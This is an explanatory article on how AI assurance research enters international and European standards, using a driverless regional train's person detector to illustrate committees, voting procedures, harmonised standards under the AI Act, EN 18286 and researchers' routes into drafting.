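# How AI assurance research reaches international and European standards bodies

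## What do standards bodies do, and what could AI assurance research give them?

AI assurance research looks for ways to show that an AI system is safe and trustworthy enough for a particular use. Standards bodies publish the technical documents that manufacturers, buyers and public authorities all refer to when they make, buy or approve a product. Both are relevant when someone has to approve a product that contains AI, such as a driverless train.

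Imagine a regional train with nobody in the cab. A camera at the front films the line ahead, and software has to recognise a person on the track early enough for the train to brake. The German research project safe.trAIn studied a problem of this kind. Its motive, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, was a looming shortage of train drivers, along with the chance to reopen lines that railways cannot run economically today. (Fraunhofer IKS is the research institute that led the work on the project's safety argument.)

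Before such a train carries passengers, an authority has to decide whether to allow it. Its engineers cannot observe how the train responds to every possible person in every possible light, so they need some other reason to believe that the software will work. Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. The manufacturer's own confidence is not enough, nor is a successful demonstration in good weather. A standard partly settles in advance how much evidence is enough and what kind is needed. Without one, each manufacturer would decide this for itself, and the authority would have to judge each decision from scratch.

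### What a standard is, and when it binds

The EU's regulation on standardisation (Regulation 1025/2012; European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application". Compliance is not compulsory. *Standard*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reprints the definition and lists the four kinds that the law recognises: international, European, national and harmonised. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law.

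A manufacturer may have little choice but to follow a voluntary standard. A railway operator can write the standard into its purchase contract, which makes compliance a contractual obligation. Approval procedures exert weaker pressure. An assessor who has worked with one standard for years will ask an applicant who departs from it to explain why the alternative is as good, and that explanation takes time and money.

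Law is the strongest route, and for railways it works in two ways. CENELEC's *Business Plan* (2019) for its railway committee separates harmonised standards from standards that the EU's Technical Specifications for Interoperability (the detailed legal rules for trains and track) make mandatory by referring to them. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to prove that its product meets those requirements. UNIFE's *International Standardisation* (2021), published by the rail supply industry's association, points out that only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write standards with this effect for EU railway law.

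These rules may change, because on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the problems that led to the revision. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and to let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before the proposal becomes law. At the current average of six years, a method that a committee takes up now would appear in a finished standard around 2032.

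### The organisations and their committees

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, was founded in 1947, is based in Geneva and has members in more than 170 countries. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, develops standards for electrical and electronic technology. Their European counterparts are CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrotechnology. UNIFE describes both as umbrella organisations for the national standards bodies. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and related digital technology.

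Committees do the drafting, and four of them matter for the train.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international standards on AI. It is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the committee that ISO and IEC share for information technology, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating and 26 observing national members and more than 800 experts. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, so most of its work was still in draft. SC 42 is also responsible for advising other ISO and IEC committees that deal with products containing AI.

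CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European standards committee for AI, with a Danish secretariat. It adopts suitable international standards, including those from SC 42, and writes its own where European law or needs require them. CEN and CENELEC have accepted a request from the European Commission for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and JTC 21 is developing them.

IEC TC 9 deals with electrical equipment and systems for railways. Its scope includes signalling, software and fully automated urban transport, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *IEC/TC 9*, which reports 213 published standards. CENELEC TC 9X, set up around 1990, is the European counterpart. Its scope includes electronic systems and "associated software" on vehicles and fixed installations, according to *CLC/TC 9X*, the committee's entry on the site of LVS, the Latvian standards body. That scope covers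 a camera whose images are processed by a neural network. The two committees work closely together. TC 9X's officers are automatically members of the advisory group to TC 9's chair, which met in Helsinki in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 9 met in Helsinki on 12.-13. May 2026* (2026) from SESKO, the Finnish electrotechnical body.

The members of these committees are countries, not companies or research institutes. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026), national delegations to a European technical committee present a national position and vote, while partner organisations and liaisons observe without a vote. In each country, a group called the mirror committee works out the national position, decides how to vote and sends experts.

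The same national mirror committee often handles both international and European work. In Britain, the national standards body, BSI, makes its committee GEL/9 responsible for the country's input to both IEC TC 9 and CENELEC TC 9X. In Germany, DIN's *CLC/TC 9X/WG 29* lists the committee DKE/K 351 as the mirror of a European railway working group, and DIN's *Merging strategy between IEC/TC9 and CENELEC/TC9X* lists it as the national committee for an IEC TC 9 project. A German researcher with a result about obstacle detection therefore has to convince the same committee first, whether the result is meant for the European or the international body. Britain has also created a subcommittee for railway standards on cybersecurity, AI and machine learning, though the documents in BSI's *GEL/9/-/6* so far all concern cybersecurity.

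CEN members have duties as well as votes. ISO's glossary describes European standards as mandatory for CEN members, which means that national standards bodies, not manufacturers, must publish each European standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, lists 34 national electrotechnical committees as CENELEC members and proposes giving them 12 months to implement the text and 36 months to withdraw conflicting standards. A sentence included in a European standard therefore becomes part of the national standards of 34 countries.

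### Kinds of document

Only some of these organisations' publications carry that weight. IEC's *International Standards and other publications* divides publications into normative documents, which record agreement on the characteristics a product or system must fulfil, and informative documents, which give background. The table follows the rules in CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables*, except for the publicly available specification, where it follows ISO.

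| Document | Content | Who agrees to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Standard (EN) | Requirements or guidance | National members, by weighted vote | Members adopt it unchanged and withdraw conflicting national standards |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements, where a full standard would be premature | National members, by weighted vote | Members announce it; conflicting national standards may stay; the committee reviews it at least every three years |
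| Technical report (TR) | Information only | National members, by simple majority | No obligation |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Specifications for an urgent market need | Experts in an ISO working group, or an outside organisation | It lasts six years at most; ISO then converts or withdraws it |
| Workshop agreement (CWA) | Whatever the participants agree, so long as it does not contradict a European Standard | The participants; anyone with an interest may join | No obligation |

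According to CEN-CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, committees choose a technical specification when they doubt they have consensus or when the subject is still developing. AI tends to meet both conditions. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and the IEC subcommittee for functional safety, SC 65A, are writing their joint requirements for AI in safety functions as a technical specification. SC 42 mentions a full standard only as a possibility for a later edition.

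Workshop agreements suit researchers because they take only ten to twelve months on average. A project funded for three years can finish one, but not a standard that takes six years. However, a workshop agreement is not binding, and CEN or CENELEC will withdraw it if a later European Standard contradicts it. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) describes these agreements as a possible starting point for a committee's later work, which is probably the most that a research team should expect from one.

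### Standards for all sectors and standards for one

SC 42 writes horizontal standards, which apply across sectors. A document on measuring the quality of training data, for example, should serve a hospital and a train manufacturer equally well. Committees for a single sector, such as railways or medical devices, then decide what, if anything, to add in a sector standard.

CENELEC set out TC 9X's policy for this in the 2019 plan. When the committee sees a need, it first checks whether another committee's standard already meets it. If so, TC 9X does nothing. If the general standard fits only partly, TC 9X writes a railway standard that refers to it and adds only what is missing. When the general standard changes, TC 9X revises the railway one if necessary. It writes a standard from scratch only if none exists.

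A result from assurance research about AI in general can therefore reach the train through SC 42, without any railway committee having to rewrite it. One small example is ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's technical report on functional safety and AI. In 2022, SC 42 approved the paperwork to identify the report as a horizontal document (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and iTeh Standards now lists it as related reading for the draft railway amendment. But a technical report is only informative, so manufacturers don't have to act on it.

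Information may also pass more easily from the AI committee, SC 42, to the railway committees than the other way. ISO's list of liaisons includes IEC TC 9 and ISO's own railway committee, TC 269, among the committees that can read SC 42's documents, but not among those whose documents SC 42 can read. SC 42 presumably learns about railway drafts from individuals who happen to work on both AI and railway standards.

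### The train in safety engineers' terms

Fraunhofer IKS describes five grades of automation (GoA) for railways. At GoA0 a driver drives on sight without automation, and at GoA1 the driver has some technical assistance. At GoA2 the train runs by itself between stops, but a driver starts it and operates the doors. At GoA3 an attendant replaces the driver, looks after the doors and can take over the driving. At GoA4 there are no driving staff on board, though a control centre can intervene. The safe.trAIn project aimed at GoA3 and GoA4.

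The IEC 62290 series already covers control systems for urban lines, including driverless ones, up to GoA4, according to the extract published by iTeh Standards. A metro can keep people off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors. A regional line runs through fields and over level crossings, so a driverless train there has to detect what is on the track ahead.

How well a self-driving train must detect what is around it depends on where and when it runs. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as the type of line, weather, speed and traffic. A manufacturer might include rain and darkness but exclude heavy snow. Testers then know which conditions to cover, and the operator knows when the train must not drive itself.

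Within those conditions, recognising a person and triggering the brake is a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A fire-resistant seat also makes a train safer, but this isn't functional safety because no such system is involved. Engineers grade each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, and the grade determines how strictly they must develop it.

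This train differs from others because its person detector is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code a programmer wrote. Under the draft amendment to EN 50716, developers collect training data, build a model whose parameters are not yet set, and design an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to make the model perform its task better. Writing the model and the algorithm is ordinary software engineering, but the trained result is harder to check. In conventional railway software, engineers break each system requirement down into smaller ones until every component has its own, and they check each step. Nobody can trace "recognise a person" to particular parts of a trained network in that way. The training data are also likely to leave out some situations that the train will meet, so testers find it hard to show how much their tests have covered.

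Engineers organise their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the train, the top claim might be that it will stop before it hits a person on the track, anywhere within its ODD. Three further claims could support it: that the detector recognises a person from farther away than the braking distance, that the brake command always reaches the brakes, and that the train slows down or stops when conditions leave the ODD. Each claim is backed by evidence, such as test results or brake measurements, and an assessor can challenge any step in the argument. Fraunhofer IKS drew up the safe.trAIn safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which presents such an argument as a diagram.

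### What research can supply

Assurance researchers can offer a standards committee terms, measurements, test methods and forms of argument.

The others all depend on agreed terms. If a manufacturer counts someone crouching beside the rail as a person on the track and the authority does not, their figures for missed detections measure different things. Terms are also comparatively easy to agree on, because a definition doesn't oblige anyone to rebuild a product. The safe.trAIn partners passed on definitions for DIN DKE SPEC 99002, a German specification of basic AI terms for railways.

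A measurement turns a property into a number, and a poorly chosen number can hide important differences. Two train-mounted detectors might each find the person in 99 of 100 test images. The first misses people at random, so it will almost certainly notice a person in time, because the camera takes many images as the train approaches. The second misses only people in dark coats at dusk, and it may miss such a person in every image until the train hits them. Researchers can supply a measure that distinguishes the two detectors.

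A test method is the procedure that produces the number. It specifies which images to use, how many, under what conditions, and who decides what each one shows. SC 42 is developing a multi-part series on testing AI systems. A form of argument is a reusable pattern for the safety case. It sets out the claims a manufacturer has to support for any detector of this kind, and the evidence that would support them. With a shared pattern, manufacturers don't each have to invent an argument, and authorities don't have to learn a new one each time.

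However, a committee cannot use every good result. A standard is legally defined as being for repeated application, so another laboratory must be able to follow the written method and get the same answer without the inventors' help. Several parties must also agree on the method, including competing companies, which will resist a measure that favours one company's sensor, and countries, which vote. Novelty helps a research paper but is almost a disadvantage here, because few people outside the original team will have tried the method.

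Someone who did not build the system must also be able to check the result. An assessor can check training images against a list of conditions with a minimum number of images for each, but not against an instruction to use "sufficiently diverse" images. In safe.trAIn, the partners from the TÜVs, German companies that inspect and certify technical systems, prepared an assessment of the safety concept. The assessment was conceptual and fell well short of approval for a train to run.

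## How does a draft become an international or European standard?

Suppose a research team has found a measure that shows whether a detector misses people at random or misses people in dark coats at dusk, and another laboratory has replicated the result. Before the measure can appear in a standard, someone has to propose a project, experts have to write the text, and national standards bodies have to vote for it, usually more than once. ISO and IEC follow much the same steps as CEN and CENELEC, but the European procedure binds its members more tightly and has extra steps when the standard is meant to support an EU law.

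### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook ISO and IEC share, allow national standards bodies, committees, committee secretariats and outside organisations with a formal liaison to propose a project. A university or a single company cannot, so a research team first has to persuade an eligible body to propose the project.

The committee's participating members, the countries that have committed to contribute and vote, normally have twelve weeks to decide on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve it. At least four countries must also each name an expert to do the work, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members, as SC 42 does. A widely supported proposal can therefore fail because too few countries can provide an expert.

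A working group then writes the text. National bodies appoint its experts, but the experts contribute in a personal capacity and do not cast national votes. Once the text is reasonably complete, the group sends it to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies usually have eight to sixteen weeks to comment. The committee seeks consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so unanimity is not required. One company that objects to a measure because its own sensor scores badly on it cannot block the draft, but several countries with the same technical objection probably can.

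In the enquiry stage that follows, ISO calls the text a Draft International Standard, and IEC calls it a committee draft for vote. All national members, including those that don't sit on the committee, have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions don't count, nor do negative votes without technical reasons.

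A draft can pass one test and fail the other. If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the 70 per cent in favour is enough. But if ten other countries also vote, 8 for and 2 against, then 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5 per cent, and the draft fails.

If the draft passes but the comments lead to technical changes, members vote again on a final draft, within eight weeks at ISO or six at IEC. The thresholds are the same, but it is too late to rewrite the text. A draft that needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. A technical specification has no enquiry and needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote.

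ISO plans projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months, and some of that time goes on administration. SC 42's draft on logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system, reached ISO's central secretariat on 17 September 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft then went for translation, and the ballot was not due to open until 18 November. A research project with a year of funding left could be waiting for about two months of it.

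### The European steps

At CEN and CENELEC, a proposal may come from a national member, a technical committee or the European Commission, among others. Once the organisations accept a project, their members must stop preparing national standards on the same subject. A working group then drafts the text, much as one does at ISO.

The public enquiry usually lasts twelve weeks, during which national members vote and send comments. In its December 2025 issue, ETUC explained that anyone in a member country can also comment through the national standards body without belonging to it, but warned that some countries close their consultation early. For a research team without a seat on any committee, the enquiry is the simplest opportunity to object to a bad test method, although the experts have settled most of the text by then.

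The working group deals with the comments, and the members then hold a formal vote on the final text. Voting normally lasts eight weeks and is weighted, so a large country's vote counts for more than a small country's.

Once a European standard is approved, members must adopt it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards. ISO and IEC impose no such duty, so an ISO member can choose not to adopt an international standard. The European duty also applies outside the EU. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the AI quality management standard EN 18286, includes a draft that lists Britain, Switzerland, Serbia and Türkiye among the countries concerned.

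### One text for both levels

Two agreements help international and European standards bodies avoid duplicating work or publishing conflicting standards on the same subject. ISO and CEN concluded the Vienna Agreement in 1991. IEC and CENELEC concluded the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016, which replaced an earlier agreement signed in Dresden.

Under both the Vienna Agreement and the Frankfurt Agreement, one organisation leads the drafting, and members vote on the text at the international and European levels in parallel. The Vienna Agreement allows either ISO or CEN to lead. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, IEC normally leads, and CENELEC offers IEC its new projects before starting them alone. If IEC TC 9 wrote a standard on obstacle detection, CENELEC's members could vote on the same draft at the same time. A text might become an international standard without becoming a European one, because European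 votes are weighted and IEC votes are not.

SC 42 and the European AI committee, JTC 21, already share projects in this way. ETUC's list of them includes the logging standard and a document on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs change. SC 42 leads both projects, so a researcher who improves the statistics in the international draft also improves the European text.

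CEN and CENELEC can also adopt an existing international standard. On 20 November 2025, they opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation. But adopting a standard doesn't make it suitable for supporting a law. The European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 differed fundamentally from the AI Act in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286 as well, and a manufacturer may end up working with both standards.

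### What a harmonised standard needs in addition

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, which the standards organisations may refuse. The current request for AI is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. Where applicable, the standards must contain methods for verification, validation and testing, with "objectively verifiable criteria". This gives assurance research an opening, because a committee can't meet that requirement with general statements about trustworthiness. The request permits the use of international standards only if they are compatible with the AI Act's definitions, aims and obligations.

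Commission officials follow the drafting but don't write any of it. Seven were registered as observers in JTC 21 when the Commission replied to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In February 2025 they and their colleagues reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. At JTC 21's meeting that November, the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, according to ETUC. Checking early makes sense because, if officials found a legal defect only after the final vote, the committee would have to reopen a text that the countries had already approved.

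The assessment uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements must also apply to products, not to a company's competence or resources. That suits a standard for a person detector better than it suits EN 18286, which covers how a company is run, although the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

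Each harmonised standard also has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the law. The Commission and manufacturers need this annex to tell which legal duties the standard covers.

If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. In its guidance on AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts a product has to show that it does not comply. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard. The Commission may then keep the citation, restrict it, or withdraw it, which ends the presumption.

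So the countries' votes decide whether a European Standard exists, but not whether it has this legal effect. If the Commission finds a finished AI standard inadequate, it can consider writing its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

### Are harmonised standards law, and can anyone read them?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that finance part of their work by selling standards. Even so, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. The case arose from a dispute over building material in Ireland. The Court based its decision partly on the legal effects of citation and partly on the Commission's control over the process, which it called "detailed monitoring".

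Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards on toys, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, overturning a lower court's 2021 judgment. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that affects them.

Under the judgment, the Commission must give free access to a standard when someone files a request for documents, according to the law professor Michael Veale, quoted in Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*. The judgment did not put every standard on a public website. CEN and CENELEC replied that their copyright remains intact, so a person who receives a standard may not be free to republish it. The claimants' lawyers expected the ruling to force a "full reset" of the European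 system. That looks exaggerated so far, because the organisations still sell standards, though free access on request gives people less reason to buy them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that the AI standards were being drafted in private. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

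This is a plausible reading of the judgment, since the Court's reasoning rests on legal effects that a draft doesn't have. It is less convincing as policy, because by the time a standard is cited, the choices that affect people's safety and rights are several months old and hard to reverse. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency in the development of these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

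### EN 18286, from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the route for the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops, checks and maintains its products.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act was law. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays. By then the Act had entered into force, so the Commission also had to align the request with the final legal text. It issued the revised version on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August, and ten weeks was not enough time to take a standard through an enquiry and a vote. But the request does not expire until 28 February 2027, which left some room for the delay.

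The working group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025. The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, and closed twelve weeks later, on 22 January 2026.

The text changed after the enquiry. The enquiry draft covered organisations that provide AI systems, while in CEN's later description the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. High-risk systems are those subject to the AI Act's detailed safety and documentation rules. The newer wording follows the law more closely, which suggests that the months between enquiry and vote were useful.

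CEN's record shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms approval that month, with citation in the Official Journal still to come. The standard was published in July. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), dated 24 July, announced it in Britain, where the AI Act is not domestic law but the national standards body is still a CEN member.

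At this point a manufacturer could buy EN 18286 and follow every clause, but would have no presumption of conformity until the standard was cited. This is easy to miss because a standard can be called harmonised before it is cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the publication, correctly called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, since a standard is harmonised if it is adopted at the Commission's request.

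Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cited it. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineers' portal Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced it on 19 October. The draft was agreed nearly two and a half years after the first request, and the rest of the procedure took exactly one year.

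EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. JTC 21 is writing separate standards for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the systems themselves, such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has clauses on data management, verification and validation, and monitoring products after sale, but they concern the company's procedures. A train manufacturer could have an exemplary procedure for testing its detector and still choose a measure that hides how often it misses people in dark coats.

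Galisai (2026), a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, proposes a division of labour that would fill this gap. General AI standards would define the process and the structure of the evidence, and each sector would set its own thresholds and acceptance criteria. For the train, the railway committees would decide how many missed detections are acceptable, and in which conditions.

### The dispute over faster procedures

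When EN 18286 was entering its enquiry, most of the other requested standards were further behind. On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the committees' work, postponed the registration of new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through their enquiry and the responsible working group had resolved the comments. A research team proposing a new European test method outside that request would have had to wait.

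The decision of 14–16 October was more controversial. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to go straight from a positive enquiry to publication, without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's commentary, lists the drafts' subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These all bear on whether a learned component works for the people it encounters.

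MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that several leaders of the AI standards projects had written a letter asking for the normal process back. They said that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. CMS also reports that drafters warned the streamlined process was likely to do serious harm.

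CEN and CENELEC replied the same day, calling the step exceptional and necessary for delivering the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their fuller defence, in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, was that the working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments, and that the public enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission supported the measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan meant to address the experts' concerns.

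The defence answers only part of the objection. National members could still reject a bad draft at the enquiry, so the measures did not remove the countries' control. They did reduce the working groups' influence, because commenting on a finished text is much weaker than having to agree to it. The treatment of comments is a bigger problem. CEN and CENELEC said that when a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version. Suppose a laboratory points out during the enquiry that a test method can't detect failures at dusk. Normally, the working group can correct the method before the final vote. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC publish the faulty method first, and manufacturers may start relying on it while the committee prepares a revision.

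Delay also left providers of high-risk systems facing legal duties without the standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them, and the European Union cited the late standards among its reasons for amending the AI Act in 2026. A flawed standard may be better than none if the committee revises it soon. The trade-off did not arise for EN 18286, because CEN and CENELEC held the formal vote after all.

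## By what routes do research results reach a committee, and who can use them?

A research team that waits for the public enquiry can only comment on a text the experts have mostly settled. To get its measure into the first draft, the team needs someone in the working group or a document the group wants to use. Researchers can join a committee themselves, work through a funded project, or pass the result to a research programme or government with its own connection to the standards bodies.

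### Joining as a national expert

Individual researchers usually take part through their national standards body. They join it, normally for a fee, and ask its mirror committee to nominate them to the European or international working group. If the committee agrees, they can propose text, comment on drafts and defend their proposals in meetings.

It helps to bring a committee something already written. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of the European AI committee JTC 21, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-standing participant in standards work. Shrishak says drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. A researcher with a finished test method could do the same. ETUC reported in December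 2025 that JTC 21's draft standard on datasets still needed more contributions. That standard will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative and complete. A team that knew how to check training images for people in dark coats could have made a useful contribution.

Few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. One persistent researcher can therefore have real influence, but the work takes more time than most research jobs allow. In late 2025, the group writing the AI risk management standard was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. In March 2025, JTC 21 issued a paper with tips on managing stress from heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025).

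Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, gives fellowships to experts in digital standardisation. Its *Following the Fellows* collects accounts from the first group funded under its current programme.

Universities give little credit for work on standards. A published standard doesn't name its authors, so a researcher who spent three years on one cannot list it as a publication in the usual way. In March 2023, the European Commission recommended that universities and research funders recognise standardisation work in researchers' careers, but the recommendation is not binding.

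Confidentiality is another difficulty. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to leave the bodies taking part in the work. Experts may go on using their own contributions, as long as this doesn't harm the use of the joint text. The team could therefore publish a paper about its measure, but not the draft clause that adopts it. Other laboratories would normally check a new method for mistakes as soon as it appeared, but under these rules most of them can't see the committee's version until the enquiry.

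### Working through a project

A research consortium can ask a CEN or CENELEC committee for a liaison, and the committee decides whether to grant it. The project's representatives can then follow the drafting, attend meetings and offer text. They cannot vote, but they do not need a nomination from each partner's national body. But a liaison lasts no longer than the project, so a team with three years of funding is likely to leave while the standard is still a draft. There may then be nobody left to explain why a clause is worded as it is.

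The partners can instead write their own document. For a CEN or CENELEC workshop agreement, they submit a plan, which the organisation publishes so that others can join. Germany's DIN SPEC is similar. A small consortium writes the document, while DIN runs the process and checks that the result doesn't conflict with existing standards. A publicly available specification from ISO or IEC is another option.

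All of these routes give the project a citable document that buyers can put in a contract. They are quick because most of the people who would disagree don't take part. This becomes a problem if a committee later wants to turn the document into a full standard, because it has to reopen the text to countries and companies that had no part in it, including any whose sensors do badly on the new measure.

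A national standards body can also join the research consortium as a paid partner, as DIN and Spain's UNE have done in EU projects. Its staff search for existing standards, find the right committee and help to write the proposal. The partners have to decide whether to include a standards body when they apply for funding, before they know whether they will have anything worth standardising. The standards body cannot promise a result, because its staff organise the mirror committee but don't control how the members vote.

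A roadmap works in the other direction, by showing researchers what the committees lack. DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE published the second edition of Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI in December 2022. It identifies 116 needs for standards or related research, and mobility is one of its main subjects. A team that can point to one of these needs has a better case for funding and a better chance of finding interested experts. But nobody is obliged to fill the gaps, and this edition predates the final text of the AI Act.

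There are few reliable figures on how many research projects lead to standards, partly because a standard may appear years after the project ends. For railways, there is at least a public list of what researchers hope to deliver.

### The railway sector's plan

Europe's Rail's *Standardisation and TSI Input Plan* (2025) lists results from the EU's main railway research programme that should lead to common rules. Europe's Rail is a partnership between the EU and the rail industry, and TSIs (Technical Specifications for Interoperability) are the legal rules for trains and track. The programme's Innovation Pillar runs research and demonstration projects. Its System Pillar works out how the parts of the railway should fit together and coordinates what goes to regulators and standards bodies. A steering group that includes the Commission and the EU's railway agency, ERA, approves the plan and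 adopted version 2.0 in Europe's Rail's *Decision of the System Pillar Steering Group* (2025).

Members of the programme proposed more than 200 topics for the first version of the plan, which came out in August 2024. The System Pillar's core group and Europe's Rail sorted them into 31 categories, putting each topic in only one to avoid duplication. The main part of the plan has 24 categories, such as the new radio system, cybersecurity and safety management. The other seven contain topics that are too immature to have a date, or so different from existing technology that the industry may need persuading. They include virtual certification and replacing on-site tests with simulations and laboratory tests, both of which matter to anyone who wants to test a detector against thousands of situations.

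None of the 31 categories is specifically about AI or perception. The main part has a category for driverless operation, "ATO GoA3/4" (ATO is automatic train operation), and a specification for detecting people on the track would fit there most naturally. A result about safety evidence could also belong under safety management.

The System Pillar proposes a channel for each topic, based on the effect on interoperability, safety and the market.

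| Channel | Suitable topics | How the result enters | What the date in the plan means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSI | Those that need to be mandatory, for example for interoperability or safety | Change request to ERA | Submission of a mature request |
| European Standard | Improvements to existing standards, and good practice that need not be mandatory | Proposal for a new project at CEN or CENELEC | Submission of a mature proposal |
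| System Pillar document | Voluntary specifications that the industry wants quickly, for example for joint tendering | Approval by the steering group | Publication |
| ISO or IEC standard | Those where the work is already international, such as cybersecurity | Proposal for a new project at ISO or IEC | Submission of a mature proposal |

The Commission can change the choice. In a final review of version 2.0, its transport department refused to let one topic become a System Pillar document because a CEN working group was already responsible for the relevant standard. It had another topic deleted because ISO was developing the standard for it, though researchers could still contribute to ISO directly.

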